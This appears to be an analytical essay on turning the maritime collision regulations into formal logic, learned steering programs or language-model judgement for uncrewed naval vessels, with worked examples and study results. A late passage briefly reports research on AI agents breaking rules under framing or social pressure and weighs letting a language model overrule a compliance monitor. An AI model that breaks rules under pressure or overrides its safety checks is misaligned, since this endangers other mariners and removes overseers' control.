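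*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), a study of road traffic, separates two tasks. Codification puts the structure of a rule into logic, and concretisation defines its terms in measurable quantities. Writing "if crossing, turn to starboard" as a logical formula is codification, while deciding which positions and courses count as crossing is concretisation. Temporal logic helps mainly with codification, but most of the disputed words in the collision regulations, such as "early", "safe" and "appreciably", need concretisation.

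### A give-way rule, step by step

Krasowski and Althoff begin with predicates, which are statements about the two ships that a computer can evaluate as true or false. A vessel must give way in a crossing if three of them are true together:

1. The other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of the vessel's bow.
2. The other ship's heading is between 5 and 175 degrees to the left of the vessel's own.
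3. The two are on a collision course. On their present courses and speeds they would pass within about two lengths of the other ship, and the distance between them, divided by their relative speed, is at most 420 seconds.

The 112.5 degrees comes from the regulations. The 5 degrees, the two ship lengths and the 420 seconds are the authors' choices.

A ship in the middle of a turn might satisfy all three predicates for a few seconds. The formal rules therefore use a persistent crossing predicate, which holds when there is no crossing now but there will be one from the next moment until 60 seconds ahead if both ships keep course and speed. The 60 seconds represents the time an officer would need to decide that the encounter will last. Because there must be no crossing at first, the predicate marks the start of an encounter, and the deadlines run from then.

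The required manoeuvre is a turn to starboard of at least 20 degrees. The authors allow 70 seconds for manoeuvring on top of the 60 for reaction, and twice that manoeuvring time for resolving the encounter. With these numbers, the rule is:

G( persistent crossing → ( F[0,130] starboard turn ∧ F[60,200] not on a collision course ) )

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". If a crossing begins at 10:00:00, the vessel must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard by 10:02:10, which is how the formula defines Rule 16's "early and substantial action". It must also be off the collision course at some moment between 10:01:00 and 10:03:20. An examiner with both vessels' tracks can check both requirements by arithmetic.

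The head-on and overtaking rules have the same form, except that an overtaking vessel may turn either way. For the stand-on vessel, the formula forbids turns of 10 degrees or more until the duty ends. It leaves out speed, which Rule 17 mentions, although the steering software also holds the speed. A power-driven vessel that repeatedly changed heading against the tide, as the ketch did in *The Taunton*, could break this formula even if a court would find that it had kept its course.

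### When the other vessel fails to act

Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. Krasowski and Althoff turn this into an emergency rule:

G( emergency → ( emergency manoeuvre U emergency resolved ) )

To detect an emergency, the software calculates everywhere the other ship could be during the next three minutes, given a limit on its acceleration and a top speed of 10 metres per second, about 19 knots. There is an emergency if the vessel, holding its own course and speed, would enter a place where the other ship could be at that moment.

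The vessel then usually steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is approaching from almost dead ahead, steering for that point would bring the two bow to bow, so the vessel first turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is approaching from almost directly astern, the vessel may only need to speed up for a while. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind the vessel, heading away, and more than two of the vessel's own lengths off.

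A rulebook, which is a set of ranked rules, combines the formulas. The emergency rule comes first, the three give-way rules share second place, and the stand-on rule comes last because the other ship may change course and turn a stand-on vessel into a give-way vessel. The give-way rules can share a rank because two ships can be in only one type of encounter at a time. With more than two ships, the duties may conflict, and the regulations do not fully rank them.

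### How a number decides a legal duty

The collision-course predicate depends on how close the ships would pass. The formula given earlier for the closest point of approach follows from the distance between two ships on steady courses. With r as the other ship's relative position and v as its relative velocity, the squared distance after a time t is

|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|².

As t increases, this falls to a minimum and then rises. At the minimum its rate of change, 2(r · v) + 2t|v|², is zero, which gives

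t = −(r · v) / |v|² and d² = |r|² − (r · v)² / |v|²,

where d is the distance at the closest point. If t is negative, the ships have already passed each other. If they have the same course and speed, v is zero and the distance never changes.

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 15 knots, and a ship 4 nautical miles away on a bearing of 050 degrees is heading west at 15 knots. Counting east and north as positive, the ship's position relative to the vessel is r = (4 sin 50°, 4 cos 50°) = (3.064, 2.571) nautical miles, and its relative velocity is v = (−15, −15) knots. Then r · v = −84.53 and |v|² = 450, so the ships are closest after 84.53 / 450 = 0.188 hours, or about 11 minutes. The square of the distance between them is then 16 − 84.53² / 450 = 0.12, so they pass about 0.35 nautical miles (650 metres) apart.

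Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2020), in *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels*, describe a common way of using these values. A duty begins when the closest distance falls below one threshold and the time to it is within a certain range. The duty ends only when the values pass wider thresholds, so that small fluctuations do not switch it on and off.

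With a distance threshold of 0.5 miles, the example counts as a crossing. The other ship is to starboard, so the uncrewed vessel must give way, normally by turning to starboard and passing behind. With a threshold of 0.3 miles, the example does not count as an encounter, so the vessel has no duty to give way. It carries on and crosses about half a mile ahead of the other ship, although Rule 15 requires a give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead if it can.

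The regulations do not specify which threshold to use. The ship's bearing moves from 50 to 54 degrees in the first five minutes, and one officer might call that an appreciable change while another would not. The engineer who set the threshold at 0.3 decided in advance that there was no risk of collision in this case. If the officer on the other ship thinks there is a risk, he will hold his course and wait for the uncrewed vessel to turn. After a collision, a court would have to decide whether there had been a risk.

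Krasowski and Althoff's formula also imposes no duty at 4 miles, whatever the passing distance, because the ships are 11 minutes apart and the limit is seven. A duty could begin only about four minutes later, when the ships are 2.5 miles apart. Their threshold of two ship lengths is 350 metres for a 175-metre ship. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), which Krasowski and Althoff co-wrote, puts a protected circle of 900 metres around each vessel, so two vessels are on a collision course if they would pass within 1,800 metres of each other. The regulations' "safe distance" is vague enough to allow either threshold.

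A small measurement error can also change the result. If the ship in the example were making 14 knots instead of 15, the passing distance would be 0.49 miles, and at 16 knots it would be 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3 miles, an error of one knot can create or remove the duty to give way.

### Provably compliant learning

Krasowski and Althoff used their formulas to restrict a program that learns to steer by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Waltz and Okhrin also used. Their simulated ship chooses from about 50 actions, nearly all of them combinations of acceleration and turning rate. A monitor tracks which rule applies. In a give-way encounter, the software projects each possible turn forward for up to 200 seconds, assuming the other ship keeps its course and speed. The program may choose only turns that keep the ships clear of each other, with a safety margin, and end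 with them off the collision course. If the ship is the stand-on vessel, it can only hold course and speed.

The researchers compared this with two programs that could choose any normal action. The baseline program earned rewards for reaching its destination and lost points for collisions. The other also earned rewards for following the collision regulations. The researchers trained each kind ten times, from different random starting points. They invented 2,000 near-collisions, keeping 30% for testing, and found 49 critical encounters in recorded traffic off the US coast. After training, they added the rule check to the two unrestricted programs.

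| Program | Reached goal, invented | Collisions, invented | Breaches per run, invented | Reached goal, recorded | Collisions, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Reward for following rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Rule check throughout | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |
| Baseline, check added later | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Reward, check added later | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |

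Rewarding the program for following the rules reduced breaches by only about a sixth, which suggests that a reward is a weak way to enforce them. The comparison somewhat favours the rule check, though, because breaches were counted with the same formulas that the check enforces, while the reward came from an earlier paper with its own reading of the regulations. Collisions are a more independent measure, and the programs with the rule check had none.

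Adding the check after training roughly halved the success rate in the invented encounters. According to the paper, the check probably pushed these programs into situations they had rarely met in training. The drop was much smaller in the recorded encounters, which were less critical. A navy that buys a trained steering program and adds a rule checker afterwards may get a vessel that obeys the rules but often fails to reach its destination.

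### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their monitor follows the rulebook, and that a vessel restricted to the approved actions therefore complies with it. The vessel did not collide in their tests, but they do not prove that it never will. They could not formally specify or verify the emergency manoeuvre because the regulations do not define what minimising the risk of collision means in an emergency.

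They also do not prove that a compliant action always exists. They tuned the numbers by hand to make the rules possible to satisfy, and left the proof for later work. Without it, a vessel could in principle enter an encounter in which no turn passes the check.

The proof assumes exactly two ships, both power-driven, on the open sea without traffic lanes or fixed obstacles. It also assumes that the vessel moves as the mathematical model predicts and has error-free data on the other ship's position, course and speed, and that no encounter has begun at the start. The emergency test further assumes that the other ship cannot exceed 19 knots. For a naval patrol, that would exclude many fast boats. Raising the limit to 40 knots would make the software declare emergencies constantly, because a boat that fast could travel two miles in any direction in three minutes.

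Krasowski and Althoff's categories seem to have the same gap as Waltz and Okhrin's. If the uncrewed vessel is heading north and a boat three degrees to starboard is on a collision course, heading 190 degrees, their definitions class the encounter as neither head-on nor a crossing. The monitor would allow any normal action until the emergency rule took over. Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two categories overlap, but not that every collision course belongs to one. Treating whatever is left over as a crossing would close the gap here too. Supporters of formal logic could reasonably count it in their favour that anyone can find the gap by reading the definitions, since in a trained network it might come to light only at sea.

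Krasowski and Althoff leave out much of the rule book. They reduce safe speed to a maximum that the simulated ship cannot exceed anyway, so none of the factors in Rule 6 has any effect. They omit fog, narrow channels, the ranking of vessel types, the precautions of good seamanship and the optional stage of Rule 17, in which a stand-on vessel may act before it has to. The collision between the Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1, at the mouth of a dredged channel, would fall outside their proof. The omitted rules include many of those that depend most on judgement, so success with the others is limited evidence that the whole set can be made exact.

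### Searching for breaches

Müller and colleagues use the formulas to look for failures. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which gives each formula a number called its robustness. The number is positive if the vessel complied and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. A search program can then vary the other ship's movements to lower the number until the vessel breaks a rule. The other ship must also obey the rules, so the fault lies with the vessel under test. The researchers train the steering program on the encounters found this way, then search again.

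One study compared three search methods with ordinary training on random encounters. In random tests, every program complied in more than 95% of runs. But many of those runs contained no encounter, and a formula such as "if crossing, then turn" is true whenever there is no crossing. Logicians call this vacuous compliance. In runs where a give-way rule applied, the program with ordinary training complied 78% of the time and the others about 90%. In encounters taken from the searches, the figures were 36% and 72 to 73%. An examiner who is told that a vessel complies 95% of the time should therefore ask in what share of the runs a rule applied.

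After the extra training, the program reached its goal in only 44 to 47% of runs in the random tests, compared with 75% after ordinary training. A compliance rate of 90% is also far from proof that the program will always follow the rules, and the paper suggests combining the method with a safeguard like Krasowski and Althoff's.

### Monitoring when the other ship's movements are uncertain

A monitor at sea has to predict what the other ship will do. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) replaced the single predicted track with a region that the other ship will very probably stay inside. The software calculates the robustness of the rule across that region and reports the range of values. A range of −1.0 to 2.4, for example, includes zero, so there may or may not be an encounter.

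Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues tried this in a laboratory tank and published the work in August 2026 as *Staying on Spec*. They used about 100 runs to learn how waves and other forces pushed a model ship off its predicted path. They added these disturbances to a simulation and used 1,500 simulated tracks to draw each region and another 1,500 to test it. Each set of regions should contain at least 95% of the other ship's possible tracks if conditions stay the same.

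In the trials, a one-metre model tug met a 2.6-metre model drillship. The tug turned away as soon as the top of the range became positive, meaning that an encounter was possible. This resembles the regulations' default that a vessel in doubt must assume a risk of collision. The baselines were ordinary signal temporal logic, which used one predicted track, and a simple monitor based on the time to the closest point of approach.

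| Head-on encounters in waves | Encounters | Detected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over a region | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One predicted track | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Time to closest approach | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The new monitor clearly did better than the one with a single track. Its advantage over the simple monitor is much less certain, because it rests on one collision and one missed encounter in ten. In crossings, both detected every encounter and had no collisions.

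The experiment tested uncertainty about the other ship's future path more than its current position, because a motion-capture system tracked both model vessels accurately. At sea, radar may miss a small boat altogether. The experiment also covered only encounters in which the tug had to give way.

In simulation, Dietrich and colleagues also doubled the time horizon in the collision test from 10 to 20 seconds, which brought the average evasive turn forward from 6.8 seconds to 4.0. They point out that an operator could change this threshold during a mission. An examiner would then need a record of every change, since the same behaviour could be a breach under one setting and lawful under another.

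Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, extended the formulas in October to encounters with up to four vessels, using a partial order of duties, which leaves some pairs unranked. In seven simulated encounters, their software could trace every breach either to a conflicting duty that ranked above the broken rule or was unranked against it, or to the lack of any manoeuvre that would have satisfied the rule. Supporters of formal logic want this kind of audit, from which an examiner can learn which rule the vessel broke and whether it had a lawful alternative.

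### Who should choose the thresholds

The thresholds remain the weakest part of the case. Müller and colleagues write that theirs come from "domain knowledge", meaning expert judgement. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) still describes checking software against the regulations as a major safety challenge, because much of their wording is ambiguous. It reports an alternative, fuzzy logic, which produces graded advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid" and so removes the sudden jump at 0.5 miles. But engineers still have to choose where each grade begins, and examiners lose the clear line between compliance and breach.

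Supporters of formal logic can reply that engineers need not guess the threshold. Ships broadcast their positions, so researchers could collect past crossings and measure how close the ships were on course to pass when the give-way vessel began to turn. They could then set the threshold where most officers would already have acted. This would probably be better than a guess, but useful encounters are scarce. Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 in a month of traffic from three large areas. Tracks also show what officers do, which may differ from what the law requires. If crews in a strait habitually pass too close, a threshold based on their tracks would let autonomous vessels do the same.

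Regulators could set the numbers instead, which would give the numbers a legal authority that neither an engineer nor a data set can provide. Krasowski and Althoff designed their formulas so that changing a number doesn't require rewriting the rule. Lercher and colleagues prove that a regulator who ranks duties more finely can rule out some lawful outcomes but never add new ones. Their proof covers changes to the ranking, but not to the thresholds inside each rule.

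A regulator could not adjust each time threshold separately. In Krasowski and Althoff's version, an encounter begins up to 420 seconds before a possible collision, the vessel has 200 seconds to resolve it, and the emergency test covers the next 180 seconds. A vessel that used all 200 seconds would have about 220 left, 40 more than the emergency test covers. If the regulator shortened the 420 seconds to 360 for crowded waters, the vessel would have only about 160 left, and the emergency rule could interrupt a lawful turn.

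One number is also unlikely to suit both roles. A wide threshold is cautious for a give-way vessel, because an unnecessary early turn usually does little harm. For a stand-on vessel, the same threshold takes away the freedom to move early. A navy could use 0.5 miles for giving way and 0.3 for standing on, but between those distances its vessel might manoeuvre when a court would say it should have held its course. Whoever chooses the numbers should probably publish them, because the officer on the ship heading west has no other way of knowing whether the uncrewed vessel's program requires it to turn.

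## The case for leaving seamanship to judgement

If a vessel's thresholds were published, other mariners could learn what its program will do, but not whether the thresholds suit the encounter. Those who would leave seamanship to judgement doubt that any fixed threshold suits every encounter. In their view, words such as "early" and "substantial" are rightly vague, because an officer who can see the whole situation will judge what they require better than a drafter who cannot.

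In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) asked whether autonomous ships need numerical rules. He accepted that programmers would find such rules easier to work with, but argued that a text defining every term in miles, degrees and minutes would be very long and still miss cases. General wording can also remain usable as ships and training change. The right number depends on the surroundings too. Two ships alone on the high seas have plenty of room, but in the Strait of Malacca, or off Skagen at the northern tip of Denmark, a turn that clears one ship may put the vessel in the path of another, whose own turn then affects a third.

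Porathe wants the regulations to stay general and the software to be exact, and suggests that engineers take their numerical limits from recorded traffic in the waters where the ship will sail. Krasowski and Althoff, whose formulas have adjustable numbers, could accept most of that. The remaining dispute is over whether a number should be binding. Porathe quotes advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, to aim for a closest point of approach of 2 nautical miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. The larger figure is more than ten times Krasowski and Althoff's threshold of 350 metres for a 175-metre ship. But the advice is only a "general guideline". An officer who passes at 1.5 miles because a fishing fleet lies on the other side has done nothing wrong, but would breach a specification with a 2-mile limit.

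Many seafarers are wary of ships without crews. In a 2018 survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, 85% considered uncrewed, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety (cited in Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022, *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*). This is weak evidence about how well software would navigate, since the question concerned remote control and 84% also saw automation as a threat to jobs. More than 60% thought automation could make parts of shipping safer if companies introduced it slowly.

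### Reading the other ship's intentions

Mariners also have to work out what another ship is about to do. Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel between the ferry St. Germain, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, and a bulk carrier heading north-east along a traffic lane. The bulk carrier's pilot recognised the ferry on radar and assumed that it would cross ahead of him, which would make his own ship the give-way vessel. He chose the right rule for that crossing and made a series of small turns to starboard. But the ferry's captain was turning to port, to run down the outside of the lane until he found a clearer place to cross, and the ships' turns brought them together.

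An autonomous vessel could cause similar confusion by planning too far ahead. Software that tracks every ship at long range might predict a conflict hours before a human would, and turn for a reason that no officer nearby could guess. Porathe proposes that the software behave as a human navigator would, and that the vessel show a purple masthead light and share its planned route. A naval vessel that has to stay hidden may be unable to show the light and will not broadcast its route, so other crews must be able to tell its intentions from its turns alone.

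This argument supports conventional behaviour more than it supports vague rules. Vague wording helps other mariners predict what a ship will do only if everyone interprets it the same way, so much depends on how far officers share a common practice.

### Who decides, and when

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the general form of the argument against fixed numbers in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a toy car or roller skates. Hart called this open texture. He argued that it arises because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. If they fix a rule's meaning in advance, they decide those cases without knowing what the cases involve.

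Hart thought most cases fall clearly inside or outside a rule, so he did not conclude that rules are useless. The same seems true at sea, where a ship dead ahead on the opposite course is meeting the vessel head-on by any reading. His argument therefore leaves many cases that formal logic can handle.

Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar and economist, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required, as with a ban on excessive speed. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and leave people guessing until a court decides. Rules are therefore better for situations that recur often in much the same form, and standards for those that are rare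 and varied. By this test, "early" should probably be defined by a number in a plain crossing between two ships in open water, but not at the mouth of a dredged channel where a tanker is waiting for its pilot.

Keeping the regulations vague does not preserve judgement on an uncrewed vessel, because any threshold in the program turns the treaty's standard into a rule. A supplier then chooses the number and may never disclose it, whereas states would have to agree on one openly. To keep judgement in Hart's sense, the navy needs either a person who decides during the encounter or software that can weigh an unforeseen situation for itself.

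### How officers apply the rules

According to *Maritime Traffic Situations in Bornholmsgat*, a study of Baltic traffic, Habberley and Taylor found in 1989 that officers differed in the distance or time before a collision at which they began to manoeuvre, though each officer was fairly consistent.

Experience seems to matter most when several ships are involved. In *A comparison study of senior and junior deck officers' interpretations* (Heffernan and O'Mahony, 2025), six newly qualified officers and six master mariners, all from the same Irish college, thought aloud about three encounters. The first was near the line between overtaking and crossing, and nine of the twelve recognised that it could be either. The second came from a real collision and included a fishing fleet. All six masters made sound decisions, but only two of the newly qualified officers assessed the situation correctly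 and acted on it. The novices tended to fix on a single rule.

The third encounter was a collision between a pilot cutter and a bulk carrier. The Dutch Safety Board had concluded that the carrier counted as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre because it was transferring a person, even though it showed no signals indicating this. Only two of the twelve, both masters, reached the same conclusion. Another master was sure that this conclusion was wrong because the signals were missing. One experienced officer, after reading the board's findings, said he had known "instinctively" that the cutter should not have been there. People who say seamanship cannot be written down have this kind of judgement in mind, though such an instinct is easier to report once the answer is known.

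*Modeling Navigator Awareness of COLREGs Interpretation Using Probabilistic Curve Fitting* (2025) covers more people in less depth. The researchers showed 101 licensed navigators diagrams of another ship on eleven relative bearings and asked what kind of encounter each one was. They converted the answers to a scale from 1 (certainly head-on) to 4 (certainly crossing). The average rose from 1.88 at 6 degrees off the bow to 2.71 at 12 degrees, and the navigators disagreed most at 10 degrees. Waltz and Okhrin, like Krasowski and Althoff, stop treating an encounter as head-on at 5 degrees, where these navigators would probably still have called it head-on. The mismatch does little harm when the other ship is to starboard, because the head-on and crossing rules then lead to the same turn.

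The answers for ships approaching from behind the beam are more worrying. From 100 to 130 degrees, the navigators largely agreed that the other ship was crossing, and they became much less sure only towards 160. But a ship closing from beyond 112.5 degrees is overtaking, so an officer who thinks it is crossing from starboard will give way to a ship that already has to keep clear. The diagrams varied only the angle, and the navigators might have done better on a bridge, but their reading is inconsistent with the text even if most of them share it.

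### Poor predictions, orderly tracks

Weber, Aylward and colleagues tested how well officers predict one another's actions. They put 19 Swedish navigators in a ship simulator at Chalmers University of Technology and ran three encounters, each with three ships. Before each run, the participants stated their own plan and what they expected the other ships to do. Of 109 predictions, 42 (38.5%) were wrong. Some participants mistook a crossing ship for an overtaking one. Yet in 51 of 58 cases, participants carried out their own plan, closely or with some adjustment. A wrong prediction often did not matter because the plan would have worked whether the other ship turned or slowed down.

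So the officers relied less on reading intentions than Porathe's argument suggests, and more on leaving room and adjusting as they went. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, then ran the same encounters with software steering all three ships. They varied how early the software acted, at 12 or 18 minutes before the closest approach, and the size of the zone it tried to keep clear. In some runs, they mixed programs from two developers. Some settings produced orderly tracks like those of the human crews, but others produced erratic ones, although the water was calm and the sensor data nearly perfect. The human tracks were orderly even though officers differ in experience and in how they read the regulations.

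This is probably the best evidence for judgement, but it has limits. The researchers compared the tracks by eye. One of the programs was an advisory tool, still in development and designed for a navigator to choose among its suggestions, and some of the human crews could consult an earlier version of it. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom concluded that autonomous ships need a common set of rules and algorithms, modelled on what professional mariners do. A supporter of formal logic could agree that a common set is needed.

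### Useful flexibility or plain error

Records of real traffic suggest that officers mostly comply with the regulations, at least by researchers' chosen measures. Fraunhofer CML (2025), a German maritime research centre, scored 305 encounters of the ship Maersk Brownsville in 2023 and counted eight as non-compliant, five of them the ship's own fault. In a second report, Fraunhofer CML (2025) scored 120 encounters of the Weser Stahl and found five breaches, all by the other ship. Overall, about 3% of the encounters were non-compliant. But two ships are a tiny sample, and the scoring depends on numbers that the regulations do not contain, such as a minimum of 300 metres when overtaking. The scoring method also identified no head-on encounters for either ship in almost a year, so it may have missed many.

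A ship's track rarely shows why an officer acted as he did. *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data* covers a year in the port of Rotterdam, where about 14% of overtaking ships took no evasive action. Some may have been careless, but others may already have been on course to pass clear. In *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, a study of mariners in Puget Sound, Rowell likewise suggests that breaches of the regulations in general may reflect either a poor safety culture or regulations that no longer match the ordinary practice of seamen.

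Some local practices contradict the collision regulations and still work. An officer on the Stena Carisma, a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at more than 30 knots, told Porathe that it kept out of the way of everything that moved because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. This broke no rule if the ferry turned before any risk of collision existed. As the stand-on vessel, it may have broken the rules by turning later, but regular traffic on the route would have expected the turn. An uncrewed patrol vessel that was new to the route and had only the regulations to go by would not have expected it.

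Some departures from the rules are harmful. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the regulations were the largest contributing factor. The analysis leaves out breaches that ended safely, so it cannot show how risky any one breach is, but it is evidence against the idea that officers depart from the rules only when their own judgement is better.

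Officers can disagree about how to give way and still all act lawfully and safely. One may turn earlier than another, or slow down instead. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* tested an algorithm using bridge simulators and maritime lecturers' assessments, and reports this variety as a main obstacle to validating the algorithm, because there is no single human manoeuvre to copy. Disagreement about which ship must give way does not have a similar range of acceptable answers, and it accounts for the clearest mistakes in the surveys. A specification could therefore be strict about which ship must give way and allow much more freedom in when and how it does so.

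### Whether software can supply the judgement

In 2023, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom thought that building seamanship into software would take more advanced neural networks and a massive amount of data. Language models are the obvious candidate because they learn from very large collections of text and can work from the words of the regulations and a description of the scene. They can take in phrases such as "substantial action" directly, whereas Larsen and colleagues had to give their learning program a measure of collision risk as a stand-in.

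*Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes one such system. A language model gets traffic data from other programs, describes it in writing and recommends a manoeuvre. The developers trained the model further to keep its advice within the collision regulations, because they thought general models could give poor or even dangerous advice. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses models that handle both images and text to recognise hazards and choose safety manoeuvres.

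*WaterVideoQA* (2026) gives an example of how access to the rules can help. In a video taken from a vessel, a boat approaches from ahead. A general model with 38 billion parameters advised slowing down and waiting for the boat to pass. The developers' system, NaviMind, uses smaller models but looks up the relevant rule first. Like the test's answer key, it identified a head-on encounter and cited Rule 14, which requires a turn to starboard. Slowing down is not reckless, but another mariner would expect the turn. One chosen example does not show how often NaviMind is right, and a small general model's mistake is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

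A language model can handle more situations than Krasowski and Althoff's monitor, which can use only what its predicates describe and so cannot account for fog, fishing fleets or pilot ladders. The model can use anything that someone can put into words or show to a camera. In the pilot cutter case, it could combine the definition of a restricted vessel with the fact that a pilot was climbing down the side, and infer that the missing signals did not matter, a connection that ten of the twelve officers did not make.

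A navy that relies on a language model's judgement loses proof of compliance. Krasowski and Althoff could prove compliance because each decision follows from a few measurable quantities. A language model's decision depends on billions of learned values, so examiners have to test it on sample situations, and no sample covers the unforeseen cases that are the reason for using the model. The model can explain a turn in words, but the explanation may not describe what actually caused it.

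An AI agent's behaviour may also be harder to predict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines how framing, context and social signals affect whether AI agents comply with rules. At sea, none of these should change which vessel gives way. An examiner could describe the same crossing in twenty ways, sometimes adding that the mission is urgent or that other vessels have been ignoring the rule, and count how often the manoeuvre changes. Human officers might also fail this test, but they vary from person to person. A navy that installs one model in fifty vessels gets the same misreading in all of them, though it can also correct them all at once.

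### Agents that obey the law

Some lawyers would build obedience to the law into AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that such agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines this proposal, which draws on the law of agency, the law governing those who act on another's behalf. Human agents must still obey the law themselves, which stops their employers from profiting by passing harm on to others. A law-following patrol vessel should likewise refuse an order from its crew ashore to hold its course across a ferry's bow.

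To refuse an order correctly, the vessel has to know what the law requires, which again depends on how it interprets vague words. If the crew invoked Rule 2 and replied that the order avoids an immediate danger on the other side, the vessel would have to judge whether that is true. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many areas of law depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not transfer easily to AI systems. The collision regulations avoid most of this problem because they mainly concern what a vessel does. An exception is a stand-on vessel's purpose, which decides whether a change of heading counts as keeping its course.

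*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". This describes a formal monitor, which permits only what its formulas allow, but not a language model, which can recite Rule 15 and still break it by crossing ahead of another vessel.

In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues (2025) accept that flexible wording is crucial at sea, but they rank the rules by priority, drawing partly on court cases. Their software logs each rule it sets aside, so its reasoning can be audited. So far they have worked through three example encounters, and the software can apply only the priorities and facts they have encoded.

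A navy could also let a language model choose among the manoeuvres that a formal monitor approves, much as Krasowski and Althoff restricted their learning program. The model could then slow down for a fishing fleet that the formulas omit, and the proof would still hold for the rules they cover. But the monitor may forbid a manoeuvre that the model assesses as necessary. Letting the model overrule the monitor would leave the proof without force in the encounters where a collision is most likely. Otherwise, the vessel will follow its formulas into the kind of unforeseen danger for which Rule 2 allows an officer to depart from the rules.

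## The case for general goals and a responsible human

A regulator can also specify what the ship must achieve, let the builder choose between formulas and trained judgement, and hold one person responsible for the result. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, took this approach in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and states may choose whether to apply it. It does not cover warships, but it is the first worldwide framework for autonomous ships, and at least one body that certifies naval craft now takes a similar approach.

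IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) gives the main argument for this approach. Its author, Liam Talbot, co-chairs the marine engineering institute's group on autonomous ships. He argues that these ships range from small survey craft to large remotely operated vessels, and that the technology is changing too quickly for rules built around particular designs.

### Goals, requirements and expected performances

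Parts I and II of the Code contain fairly specific duties, such as keeping logs and having a master. Part III covers functions such as navigation, fire protection and rescue, and each of its chapters begins with a goal. For navigation, the goal is "to provide for safe navigation". Functional requirements under each goal set out what the ship must be able to do, and expected performances under many of those requirements describe how a ship can show that it meets them. The provisions use "should" because the Code is not binding, but a state that applies it can make them conditions for a certificate.

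For collision avoidance, the functional requirement is that the navigation system has "a means to take action in accordance with COLREG". Three expected performances follow:

- Decisions to change course or speed are timely and stay within the ship's safe operating limits.
- Avoiding action is based on an assessment of the risk and of what is needed to avoid it.
- The action does not lead to another situation with an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

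None of these contains a number. In the patrol's morning encounter, where the merchant ship would pass about 650 metres away after 21 minutes, they do not determine whether there is a risk of collision or when a turn would be timely. The definition of intolerable risk, a level that is neither negligible nor tolerable, is circular. One builder could use Krasowski and Althoff's threshold of two ship lengths and another the Nautical Institute's 2 nautical miles, and each could argue that its ship complies.

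The third expected performance adds something useful in the crowded waters that worried Porathe. An examiner can test for it by replaying an encounter and adding a third ship where the vessel would turn.

The Code also states that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships. This supports the view that having no crew does not entitle a vessel to priority under Rule 18 of the collision regulations.

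### From normal operation to a contingency plan

The Code deals with much of the uncertainty by limiting the conditions in which the software may decide. Each ship has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits in terms of area, weather, traffic, data links and the division of tasks between people and software. Each system aboard also has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended, and must be able to detect whether it is inside that range.

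Suppose a small container ship sails along a coast with nobody aboard. Its envelope allows one radar in clear weather but requires two in fog.

1. **Degraded state.** One radar fails on a clear afternoon. The radar system has left its design domain, but the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope, so it continues and alerts the operators ashore.
2. **Fallback state.** Fog comes down, and the ship can no longer stay inside its envelope. It carries out a response that its designers chose in advance, perhaps to leave the traffic lane, slow to five knots and wait in a quiet area until the fog lifts.
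3. **Contingency plan.** The engine fails, and the current carries the ship back towards the lane. The fallback no longer works, so the operators anchor the ship remotely, warn nearby traffic and call a tug.

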